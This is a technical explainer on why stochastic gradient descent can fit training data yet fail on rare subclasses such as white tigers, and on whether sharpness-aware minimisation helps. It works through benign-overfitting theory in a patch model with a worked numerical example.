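# Why stochastic gradient descent can fit its training data yet fail on an under-represented subclass, and whether sharpness-aware minimisation prevents it

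## Fitting the training data and failing on a subclass

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right label for a set of labelled examples. The usual measure of success is average accuracy on new examples from the same source, which can hide failures on a small subclass. If 4% of tiger photographs show white tigers and the rest show yellow ones, a model that gets every yellow tiger right and half of the white ones wrong still scores 98% on tigers. The same model may have labelled every training photograph correctly, including the white tigers, so its developers would not see the problem in the training results either.

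*Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives the white tiger as an example of an atypical subclass, a kind of example that is rare within its class and has no label of its own. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), relies on the features of the majority, while a newer variant, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), learns more of the rare pattern. If they are right, changing the optimiser would recover part of those two points without new data or labels.

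### A documented case

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from radiology, a network that other researchers had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and found that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, which means they had already been diagnosed. The network's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. The patients without a drain are the untreated ones, whose lives may be in danger.

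The same team studied a network that detects hip fractures. It found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. It therefore missed about four subtle fractures, so 6% of the cases accounted for a third of all misses. Catching those four would have raised the overall detection rate by just over half a percentage point.

Rarity alone doesn't explain which subclasses a network fails on, though. In a collection of limb X-rays, images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network did better on them (0.98) than on abnormal cases in general (0.91). Metal is conspicuous on an X-ray, so the strength of a subclass's visual signal seems to matter as well as its frequency. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report only test performance, so their cases establish a gap between subclasses but not that the networks had fitted the rare training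 images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats such gaps as a current problem in medical imaging, because developers often lack the records they would need to define the subgroups.

### Why a perfect fit settles so little

Training lowers the training loss L(w), the average penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions over the n training examples, where w stands for all the weights. Test error is the share of new examples that the trained model gets wrong. Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have many more weights than training examples, so they can reach a very low training loss and still have a high test error.

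Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 86 to 89% test accuracy, depending on the regularisation. When they replaced every label with a random one and kept the training settings, the network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, on the classical account, a learner simple enough to guarantee good generalisation should fail to fit random labels.

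The runs in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels are more relevant to white tigers. The network still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted. It had learned the remaining signal and memorised the corrupted labels in the same set of weights.

A training loss of zero does not determine the weights. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives a very small example. The inputs are strings of plus and minus ones, and the label is the product of the first two entries. One network has a separate neuron for each training string that fires only on that string, so it fits the training data but outputs zero on every other string. Another network's neurons depend only on the first few entries, and it classifies every string correctly. Both have zero training loss, and which kind of solution a real network reaches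 depends on the path training takes.

### The two update rules

SGD takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a small step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, and L is now the loss on the batch.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, changed the target. Instead of a point with low loss they looked for a point whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

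minimise over w the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ τ

The number τ is the perturbation radius. Finding the true maximum in a space of millions of dimensions costs far too much, so they treated the loss near w as a straight slope. On a straight slope the worst point within distance τ lies directly uphill, which gives SAM's practical update:

w̃ = w + τ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η ∇L(w̃)

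The first line copies the weights and moves the copy uphill, to where the loss is higher. The second takes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradients instead of SGD's one, and about twice the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also ran SGD for twice as many passes through the data and reported its better score. Because the uphill move has length τ even when the gradient is small, SAM keeps moving near a minimum instead of settling there. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Oikonomou and Loizou, 2025) guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the minimum, even when the loss is well behaved and every step uses the whole training set.

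SAM's update only roughly approximates its objective. It ignores that w̃ changes with w, and when Foret and colleagues restored the missing terms in an early experiment, performance got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM works by faithfully minimising its stated objective. Chen and Zhou (2026) argue in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that applying the gradient from w̃ at w need not lower the worst loss nearby. They plotted the loss surface around a network during training and found that the gradient from w̃ points closer to the point of highest loss nearby than the gradient at w does, but only roughly, and with an accuracy that varies a lot as training proceeds. What a SAM-trained network learns depends on this update, even where it departs from the intended objective.

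### Sharp and flat minima

The sharpness of a set of weights w is the most the loss can rise within the radius, or the maximum of L(w + ε) minus L(w). A minimum is sharp if a small move raises the loss a lot, and flat if it doesn't. Near a minimum the loss surface looks like a bowl, and moving a distance τ in its steepest direction raises the loss by about ½λτ², where λ is the largest curvature (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Foret and colleagues measured λ at about 24 for a network trained without SAM and about 1 for the same network with it. At their default τ of 0.05, the loss would rise by about 0.03 without SAM and 0.001 with it.

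Why should flatness help on new examples? Their theoretical case is a bound. With high probability over the draw of the training set, and under some technical conditions,

expected loss on new data ≤ maximum of L(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ τ + h(‖w‖² / τ²)

where L is the loss on the whole training set and h is some increasing function. Low loss across the neighbourhood, together with small weights, caps the loss on new data. But the cap is on the average. A bound that leaves room for two points of error leaves room for all of it to fall on white tigers.

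The experimental evidence for SAM was stronger. SAM cut test error from 2.2% to 1.6% for one CIFAR-10 network, and from 20.3% to 18.4% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly flipped, training with SGD gave 68.8% accuracy on clean test images, and training with SAM gave 93.4%.

Sharpness-aware minimisation has held up better than the explanation that it works because flatter minima generalise better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a network's parameters can be changed so that it computes the same function at an arbitrarily sharper minimum. With the common ReLU neurons, for example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the curvature but not the outputs. Wen, Li and Ma (2023),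 in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found small networks whose flattest solutions fail on new data, although sharpness-minimising algorithms still generalise in some of these cases. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined larger models, mostly transformers, and found that sharpness correlated poorly with generalisation.

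In the most direct test, Harwani finds that the two networks for plus-and-minus-one strings are equally flat, measured by total curvature. In experiments on modular addition, SAM by itself produced much flatter transformers that had still only memorised their training sums. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, did get them to generalise, and adding SAM to weight decay got them there in as little as a quarter of the passes through the data. Modular addition has no rare subclass, so these results don't directly show whether SAM learns white tigers, but they do show that flatness is not a sufficient reason to expect it to. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) set flatness aside and look for another possible reason in how the uphill move changes what the network learns from each step.

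### Subclasses, rare classes and minority groups

Evidence about SAM and under-represented data comes from three situations, and a result in one may not hold in another. The first is an atypical subclass, such as white tigers, which nobody has labelled separately and a developer may not know about. The second is a rare class, where the label itself is scarce, for example a species with twenty photographs in a collection where others have thousands. Developers can count labels, so they can at least see this problem and show the network those photographs more often. The third is a minority group, which is a rare combination of a label and some other recorded attribute.

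The standard example of a dataset with a minority group is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network labelled every group's training images perfectly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to classify hair colour and blond men are the smallest group, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA. Training accuracy was at or near 100% in every group, so there was almost no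 training error left to correct, and the failures came from poor generalisation to new images.

Waterbirds differs from the tiger example because its backgrounds are misleading. A network that relies on scenery can mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. A white tiger need not resemble any other class, and may only lack the orange coat that the network learned first. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates imbalance between classes, imbalance between attributes, and misleading correlations, and finds all three in Waterbirds. Across more than 10,000 trained models, existing remedies helped with some of these problems but not others, which is a good reason to distinguish them.

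### The long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the best achievable accuracy can depend on fitting single atypical examples. Suppose that each class is a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, with a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. In a dataset of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. Such a lone example may come from a kind with a frequency of around 1/n, in which case similar examples will probably appear in new data and learning its label will help classify them. It may instead be an outlier from a kind so rare that fitting it will hardly affect accuracy. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that avoids fitting all lone examples also misses the useful ones.

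In the simplest version of the model, where each kind is a single point with a correct label, the cost comes out as

expected error ≥ best achievable error + c × (expected number of once-only training examples that the model gets wrong)

where c depends only on n and on how the frequencies are spread. Feldman works an example with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 samples and a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th commonest kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples appear once, and failing to fit them costs about seven points of accuracy, in a problem where even the best learner would get about 15% wrong.

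In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the effect in real images. They scored each training example by how much the model's accuracy on it depended on training on it. On ImageNet, about 32% of examples scored high. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set, a real but modest difference. The links they found between individual training and test images are more persuasive. For 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set), accuracy depended markedly on particular memorised training images, and for 1,298 of those it depended on just one.

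Whatever makes SAM resist fitting flipped labels might also make it resist fitting lone white tigers. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise much of the field for failing to distinguish atypical examples from noise. But random flips on CIFAR-10 fall mostly on ordinary images, whose true labels the network can infer from thousands of similar ones. In Feldman's account, leaving those flipped labels unfitted does not hurt accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether SAM also resists fitting rare examples.

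White tigers at 4% of a class are also more common than the examples that drive Feldman's long-tail argument, since a class of 500 photographs would contain twenty. To extend the argument from single points to whole subpopulations, Feldman also assumes coupling, meaning that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation is correlated with its predictions on the others. Coupling holds for white tigers if the network fitted the training photographs using the white coat, but not if it used accidental details of each picture, such as a branch in the corner or sensor noise. The training loss is zero in both cases, and the long-tail argument doesn't determine which one gradient descent will produce. Determining that requires a model of the data that separates signal from noise, such as the patch model.

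## How gradient descent divides its learning between signal and noise

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, calculated how much signal and how much noise SGD learns from simplified images. Part of each image carries a signal that predicts the label, and the rest is random noise that differs from image to image. Chen and colleagues found that SGD fits the training data completely whether or not it has learned enough signal to classify new images.

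### The patch model

An input consists of P patches, each a vector of d numbers, much as a photograph consists of small squares. The model generates an example in four steps:

1. Draw the true label ŷ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Pick one patch at random and fill it with the signal ŷμ. The vector μ is the same for every example.
3. Draw a noise vector ξ, whose d entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ_p², and put a copy of it in each of the other P−1 patches.
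4. Record a label y, which equals ŷ with probability 1−p and −ŷ with probability p.

If the task were to tell tigers from some other animal, μ would stand for the tiger's coat, −μ for the other animal's, and ξ for branches, lighting and sensor noise. The noise has no connection with the label, so it can't help on a new image. But each training image has its own ξ, which a network can use like a fingerprint to recall that image's label. (In step 2, Chen and colleagues' definition has the recorded label y where their gradient formulas have the true label ŷ. Only the second reading makes a flipped label wrong.)

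Because the flips are random, no classifier can have an error below p on new examples. When a network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, the overfitting is benign if the test error is still close to p and harmful if it stays well above p.

The network has m positive filters and m negative ones. Each filter is a vector w of d weights. The network takes the dot product of w with every patch, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and adds up what remains:

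response of w = ReLU(⟨w, ŷμ⟩) + (P−1) × ReLU(⟨w, ξ⟩)

The output f(x) is the average response of the positive filters minus the average response of the negative ones, and its sign is the predicted label. Training changes the filters but not the second layer, which does the averaging and subtracting. The loss on example i is log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), which approaches zero as the margin y_i f(x_i) grows.

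Chen and colleagues built on two earlier analyses. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied inputs with two patches and introduced the method of tracking signal and noise separately. They kept the noise exactly orthogonal to the signal, flipped no labels, and used a smoother activation function than ReLU. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) switched to ReLU, added flipped labels and dropped the orthogonality. Both papers covered gradient descent on the whole training set. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to P patches and random batches.

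### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

During training a filter only ever meets the signal vector and the n noise vectors of the training examples. Every gradient is therefore a combination of those vectors, and after any number of steps a filter has the form

w = w₀ + jγ μ/‖μ‖² + (1/(P−1)) × Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

Here w₀ is the filter's random starting value, and j is +1 for a positive filter and −1 for a negative one. The signal coefficient γ measures how far the filter has learned the signal, and the noise coefficient ρ_i measures how far it has memorised the noise of example i. Dividing by the squared lengths puts both coefficients on the scale of the network's output, so γ is roughly the filter's response to the signal of its own class, and ρ_i is roughly its combined response to the noise patches of example i. All the coefficients start at zero.

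How they grow depends on how much each example still pulls on the weights. Write

g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i)))

This is ½ when the network is undecided about example i and close to zero once it fits the example confidently. One step of SGD with learning rate η and batch size B then changes the coefficients as follows:

γ ← γ + (η‖μ‖²/(Bm)) × (sum of g_i over correctly labelled examples − sum of g_i over flipped examples)

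ρ_i ← ρ_i + (η(P−1)²‖ξ_i‖²/(Bm)) × g_i, for an example in the batch with y_i = j

The sums in the rule for γ include only the batch examples whose signal patch activates the filter, meaning that the patch's dot product with the filter is positive. Likewise, ρ_i changes only if ξ_i activates the filter.

Correctly labelled examples of both classes push γ up, since a positive filter should respond more to μ and less to −μ. Examples with flipped labels push γ down. If an example's label is opposite to the filter's sign, ρ_i falls instead of rising, but only until the filter stops responding to ξ_i. ReLU's slope is then zero, so ρ_i stops falling, and these negative coefficients stay small in magnitude.

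### The ratio of signal to noise

Consider one pass through the training data early on, when all the g_i are similar. The signal is common to every example, so γ receives about n pushes, each proportional to ‖μ‖². The coefficient ρ_i receives only one push, because ξ_i appears in only one example, but that push is proportional to (P−1)²‖ξ_i‖², and ‖ξ_i‖² is close to σ_p²d. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio is

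γ/ρ_i ≈ n‖μ‖² / ((P−1)²σ_p²d)

The filter learns more of the signal because the examples share it, but it also learns more of a noise vector the longer that vector is. With 100 examples of two patches each, σ_p = 1, a million dimensions, and a signal of length 10, each noise vector is about 1,000 long, a hundred times the length of the signal. The ratio of signal learning to noise learning is then 0.01, meaning that the filter has learned a hundred times as much about each training example's noise as about the signal.

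This ratio keeps the same order of magnitude for the rest of training. When a filter responds to the noise of an example from its own class, the update strengthens that response, so the filter keeps responding. The g_i also stay comparable, through what Kou and colleagues call automatic balance. An example's margin is close to the average of its noise coefficients across the filters. If its margin falls behind those of other examples, its g_i is larger, so its noise coefficients grow faster and the margin catches up.

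Balance also explains how the network can learn the right signal from partly wrong labels. As long as no flipped example has a much larger g_i than the correct ones, the correct examples have more total effect on γ than the flipped ones, and γ rises. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the g_i of two examples can differ by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, so the argument works only when well under 1% of the labels are flipped. Training may tolerate more flipped labels than the proof allows, since the network in a simulation by Kou and colleagues still learned the signal with a flip rate of 10%.

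γ can fall when a random batch contains mostly flipped examples. Chen and colleagues show that enough batches contain a good share of correct examples for γ to rise over a longer stretch. They also compare the noise coefficients at the ends of whole passes through the data, when every example has been used equally often.

### From the ratio to the threshold

Now give the trained network a new example, with true label ŷ and fresh noise ξ. The signal patch moves the output by about γ towards the correct label. The memorised noise moves it too, since the filter's response to the new noise patches contains the sum

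Σ_i ρ_i ⟨ξ_i, ξ⟩/‖ξ_i‖²

Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each fraction ⟨ξ_i, ξ⟩/‖ξ_i‖² has a random sign and a size of only about 1/√d. Because the signs are random, the sum of n such terms is only about √n times as large as one term. If ρ is the typical size of a noise coefficient, memorised noise therefore disturbs a new example by about ρ√(n/d). The random starting weights also disturb it, but Chen and colleagues assume a starting scale small enough that this effect is no larger.

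The network classifies most new examples correctly if the signal outweighs this disturbance:

n‖μ‖² / ((P−1)²σ_p²d) > √(n/d)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n‖μ‖⁴ > (P−1)⁴σ_p⁴d

With 100 examples, a million dimensions and a signal of length 10, both sides of the first inequality equal 0.01, so this case is on the boundary. Doubling the signal's length to 20 quadruples γ to four times the typical disturbance, and the network makes few mistakes. Halving the original length to 5 reduces γ to a quarter of the disturbance, and the network does little better than guessing.

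Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 turns this estimate into a guarantee. For any target ε, and under conditions on the dimension, learning rate and other quantities, SGD will with high probability reach a training loss of ε or less. At that point:

- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁dP⁴σ_p⁴, the test error is at most p + ε;
- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃dP⁴σ_p⁴, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The theorem doesn't specify the constants C₁ and C₃ or cover the region between the two bounds. Writing P−1 instead of P changes only the constants. The same paper has a theorem for SAM, in which the required signal strength hardly depends on d.

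The proof of the benign half gives slightly less than the statement. What it establishes is

test error ≤ p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (C₂(P−1)⁴σ_p⁴d))

where C₂ is another constant. The exponent is, up to that constant, the square of the signal's advantage over the disturbance, as one would expect when the disturbance behaves like a Gaussian variable. Just above the threshold the exponential term is a fixed number, which need not be small. To bring it below an arbitrary ε, n‖μ‖⁴ has to exceed the threshold by a further factor of about log(1/ε). The transition is real, but the test error falls towards p gradually as the signal gets stronger.

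For the harmful half, the proof has to show that mistakes occur, and a weak signal alone doesn't establish that. Chen and colleagues borrow the argument from Kou and colleagues. Below the threshold there is a fixed vector v, very short compared with the noise, such that adding v to both ξ and −ξ changes the two noise outputs by a total of at least four times what the signal can contribute. So at least one of the four noise vectors ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v must produce an output as large as the signal's. Because v is so short, shifting the noise by v barely changes its distribution, so the four cases are almost equally likely and each has a probability of at least 0.22. When the noise output is that large, it favours the wrong label half of the time, so the network gets at least 11% of new examples wrong, measured against their true labels. For a small flip rate, that gives the p + 0.1 in the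 theorem.

### Why the training loss vanishes either way

The theorem's guarantee about the training loss does not depend on the signal strength. With d much larger than n, the training noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a filter can raise its response to one example's noise while hardly affecting its response to the others. This works just as well for examples with flipped labels. To prove that the loss converges, Chen and colleagues compare the trained network with a reference network whose filters contain only their starting weights and the training noise, with no learned signal.

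Even in the benign case, the network fits the training set mainly through noise. Under the theorem's conditions, the signal adds at most 0.25 to the margin of any training example, while some filters' noise coefficients for that example exceed 2 early in training. The network succeeds on new examples because the memorised noise largely cancels out on them but the signal doesn't. A developer therefore can't tell from a low training loss which side of the threshold the network is on.

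More training doesn't help below the threshold, because γ and the ρ_i grow in proportion. Kou and colleagues note that in their version both bounds on the test error hold for a very long time after the loss has converged. More data does help, because the threshold depends on n, but halving the required signal strength takes sixteen times as many examples. This dependence becomes important when a signal appears in only some of the examples.

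Signal and noise grow together because ReLU has the same slope for every active filter. Cao and colleagues instead used max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2, whose slope increases with the response, so whatever a filter already responds to most strongly grows fastest. Whichever of signal and noise first reaches a substantial size then dominates, and the coefficients of the other stay near their starting scale. The signal dominates when n·SNR^q is large, where n is the number of training examples and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d). For fixed n, the signal strength needed grows like √d, whereas with ReLU it grows only like the fourth root of d. Whether gradient descent learns both signal and noise or mainly one of them therefore depends on the activation function, so the exact form of either threshold may not carry over to other networks.

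### The threshold in simulation

Chen and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 20 training examples, no flipped labels and noise variance 1. They trained a network with m = 10 for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, using the whole training set at each step, and varied the dimension from 1,000 to 20,000 and the signal strength from 0 to 10. For each combination, they estimated the test error on 1,000 new examples and averaged it over ten runs.

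The training loss fell below 0.05 in every setting, even at strength 0, where the inputs contain no information about the label and fitting the data requires memorising noise. The test error was high where the signal was weak and the dimension large, and low where the signal was strong. According to the theorem, the signal strength at the boundary should grow with the fourth root of d, roughly doubling between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions. Chen and colleagues don't report how many patches they used, and the theorem's constants are unknown, so the experiment supports the general pattern but can't confirm where the boundary lies.

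Repeating the experiment with batches of 10 gave a similar pattern. Further runs used learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 1. The benign region was larger at 0.1 and 1 than at 0.01, so SGD worked with weaker signals. The theorem can't explain this, because it assumes a small learning rate and its threshold doesn't depend on the learning rate. SGD's learning rate therefore has to be tuned before SGD is compared with another optimiser.

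Kou and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 10% of labels flipped. With 20 examples, 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, the training loss went to zero and the test error settled at 0.1, the best possible value. Their theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples, which is 400 here, so the benign outcome also occurs outside the conditions under which they proved it.

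### How far the result carries

The requirement on dimension is the hardest to reconcile with real images. It keeps the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, and in Chen and colleagues' version too, d must be at least of order n². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be about 2.5 billion numbers per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Real backgrounds also resemble one another, so memorising one forest background affects how the network treats images with similar backgrounds. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks similarly assumes very high dimension.

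Benign overfitting doesn't always require high dimension. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved it for two-layer ReLU networks when the dimension stays fixed and the number of examples grows. Their networks start from a special arrangement, which ordinary networks don't have, in which some neurons respond only to small regions of the input space. Those neurons fit the noisy labels with narrow spikes, and the rest of the network learns the underlying pattern.

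The boundary between benign and harmful overfitting moves when the architecture or training method changes. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses a two-layer transformer on data with two orthogonal signals, each present in half of the examples, and again finds both kinds of overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on inputs altered by an adversary. It places the boundary where n·SNR² is of constant order, and simulations with 2 to 22 training examples showed a clear line of that shape. In Chen and colleagues' model, n·SNR² is the ratio γ/ρ_i, if the SNR also counts the P−1 copies of the noise. The boundary there is at a ratio of only about √(n/d), so their network can overfit benignly with far less signal.

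Noise does not always dominate the fit. In a simulation in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), a two-layer convolutional network was trained without flipped labels, and its largest signal coefficient stayed above its largest noise coefficient throughout 200 steps. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) uses the same decomposition to study training with privacy protection. It describes a case where the noise coefficients instead grow to a constant size while the signal stays near its starting level. The decomposition has applied across more settings than any particular threshold has.

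Deep networks may not follow the two-way split. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large convolutional and residual networks reach their best test performance after fitting all the noisy labels, even when many labels are noisy. Theories of shallow networks had predicted that fitting those labels would eventually harm test performance. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which networks that fit noisy data typically show "tempered" overfitting, where the test error settles somewhat above the best possible. Its own bound for regression with corrupted labels leaves an error proportional to the share of labels corrupted. These findings suggest that the patch model exaggerates how abruptly a real network switches from success to failure.

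*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) raises the most relevant objection for rare subclasses. Xu and Chen point out that data with many atypical examples should often fall on the harmful side of the threshold, yet harmful overfitting is rare in large networks, and Feldman and Zhang found that memorising atypical images can improve accuracy. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. When they let the distribution differ between classes, the network could learn implicit features from what earlier models treated as noise, and these features improved its accuracy on long-tailed data.

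In Chen and colleagues' model, memorising the noise ξ can't help classify new examples, because ξ is independent of the label by construction. If the background or build of a white tiger carries some information about its class, memorising a training photograph could help classify the next white tiger, and the patch model would overstate the harm of memorisation. The model also has only one signal, with the same strength in every example, so it has no rare subclass for SGD to fail on. To represent white tigers, it would need a second kind of example, whose signal is weaker or points in another direction.

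## Why the common signal is learned and the rare one is not

The patch model can represent a rare subclass in several ways. The subclass can carry the ordinary signal in a weaker form, as a tiger photographed in mist does. It can have its own signal that appears in few examples, such as a white coat. Or it can depend on a common signal that the network doesn't learn because a stronger one is present. For example, every tiger has stripes, but the network may learn to classify nearly every tiger by its orange coat before it has learned much about stripes. If the stronger signal usually appears with another class, as the backgrounds in Waterbirds do, it also pushes the network towards the wrong label for minority examples.

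### A second signal in the patch model

Suppose a fraction 1−π of the examples have the usual signal patch ŷμ and the remaining fraction π have the patch ŷv, where v is orthogonal to μ. The rest of the model is unchanged. The scaling argument below ignores constant factors and is not a theorem, because Chen and colleagues prove their threshold only for a single signal.

A filter now has two signal coefficients, γ_μ and γ_v. Only the examples with a v patch change γ_v. There are πn of them in one pass through the data, and each gives a push proportional to ‖v‖², so

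γ_v/ρ_i ≈ πn‖v‖² / ((P−1)²σ_p²d)

This ratio is π times the ratio for an equally strong signal that appears in every example. The noise coefficients grow as before. The network therefore learns the rare signal more slowly but memorises noise just as fast, so it can fit the white tigers in its training set about as quickly as the yellow ones.

On a new white tiger, the response to v has to outweigh the disturbance from memorised noise. If the filters have memorised the noise of all n training examples, that disturbance is about ρ√(n/d), and the condition becomes

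π²n‖v‖⁴ > (P−1)⁴σ_p⁴d

The rare signal must be 1/√π times as strong as a signal that every example carries, which is five times as strong at π = 0.04.

The theorem's conditions lead to this case, because noise does most of the fitting for every example. Suppose instead that the common signal is strong enough to fit the majority by itself. The majority's g_i (the pull that each example still has on the weights) then drop to nearly zero before those examples have left much noise in the filters. Only the πn minority examples memorise noise, the disturbance shrinks to about ρ√(πn/d), and the condition is

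πn‖v‖⁴ > (P−1)⁴σ_p⁴d

The rare signal now needs only π^(−1/4) times the strength that the common signal needs, or 2.2 times at π = 0.04. The same condition applies to a network trained on the minority alone, with πn examples instead of n. The majority examples still carry no information about v, but they no longer interfere with learning it.

### A worked example

In an example training set of 100 images, 96 contain the common signal and four contain the rare one. Each image also has one noise patch of 25,600 dimensions with σ_p = 1. Both signals have length 6, so the signals differ only in frequency.

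If every example contained a signal of this length, the ratio of signal to disturbance would be ‖μ‖²√(n/d) = 36/16 = 2.25. The ratio is 96% of that, or 2.16, for the common signal and 4%, or 0.09, for the rare one. If the disturbance is Gaussian, the network misclassifies about 1.5% of new common examples and 46% of new rare ones, which is close to guessing. Its overall accuracy is still about 97%.

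These percentages depend on constants that the argument ignores, but the contrast is too large for those constants to remove. The test-error bound that Kou and colleagues proved for one signal has the square of this ratio in its exponent. That square is 4.7 for the common signal and 0.008 for the rare one, which is too small for the bound to guarantee anything.

In this example γ_μ is only about 0.14 times a typical noise coefficient, so the model memorises the noise in all 100 images. If it memorised the noise in only the four rare images, the rare signal's ratio would rise to 0.45 and the error on rare images would fall to 33%. When it memorises the noise in all 100, the rare signal would need a length of about 29 for the model to classify rare images as accurately as common ones.

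If the four atypical images carry μ/2 instead of a signal of their own, both kinds of image train the same coefficient, and the filter responds half as strongly to an atypical image as to a typical one. The ratios are about 2.2 for typical images and 1.1 for atypical ones, which give errors of 1.4% and 14%. The error on atypical images is still far lower than with a separate signal of full strength, because the shared coefficient is learned mostly from the 96 typical images.

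The same scaling fits the limb X-rays with metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases. A signal that rare would need to be about three times as strong as one present in every abnormal case, which is plausible for something as conspicuous as metal.

### A race between two features

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the minority lacks the common feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to rely on the features it learns fastest. In the paper's data model, every example has one patch with a slow feature of strength s_slow and another with noise. A third patch contains a fast feature of strength s_fast in a share q of the examples and is blank in the rest. If stripes are the slow feature and an orange coat is the fast one, white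 tigers are the examples with the blank patch.

The network passes each dot product z through the cubic function z³ instead of ReLU. Let x_fast and x_slow be a filter's dot products with the two features, each scaled to length one. A patch with the fast feature adds (s_fast·x_fast)³ to the output, and the derivative of this with respect to x_fast is 3s_fast³x_fast². Averaging over the training set brings in the share q, so one step of gradient descent gives

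x_fast ← x_fast + 3ηg × q × s_fast³ × x_fast²

x_slow ← x_slow + 3ηg × s_slow³ × x_slow²

where g is about ½ early in training. Both dot products start at random values of similar size, so the fast feature wins if q·s_fast³ is larger than s_slow³. Taking cube roots gives the condition in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem:

q^(1/3) × s_fast > s_slow

The winner takes nearly everything, because growth proportional to the square of the current value is faster than exponential. If both start from the same value, then by the time the fast feature takes off, the slow one has grown only by a factor of about

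1 / (1 − s_slow³/(q·s_fast³))

With q = 0.96 and a fast feature 1.5 times as strong as the slow one, this factor is 1.4. By the theorem, gradient descent learns the fast feature while every filter's response to the slow feature stays near its random starting size, up to logarithmic factors. Nguyen and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for SAM and use their analysis to design a resampling method.

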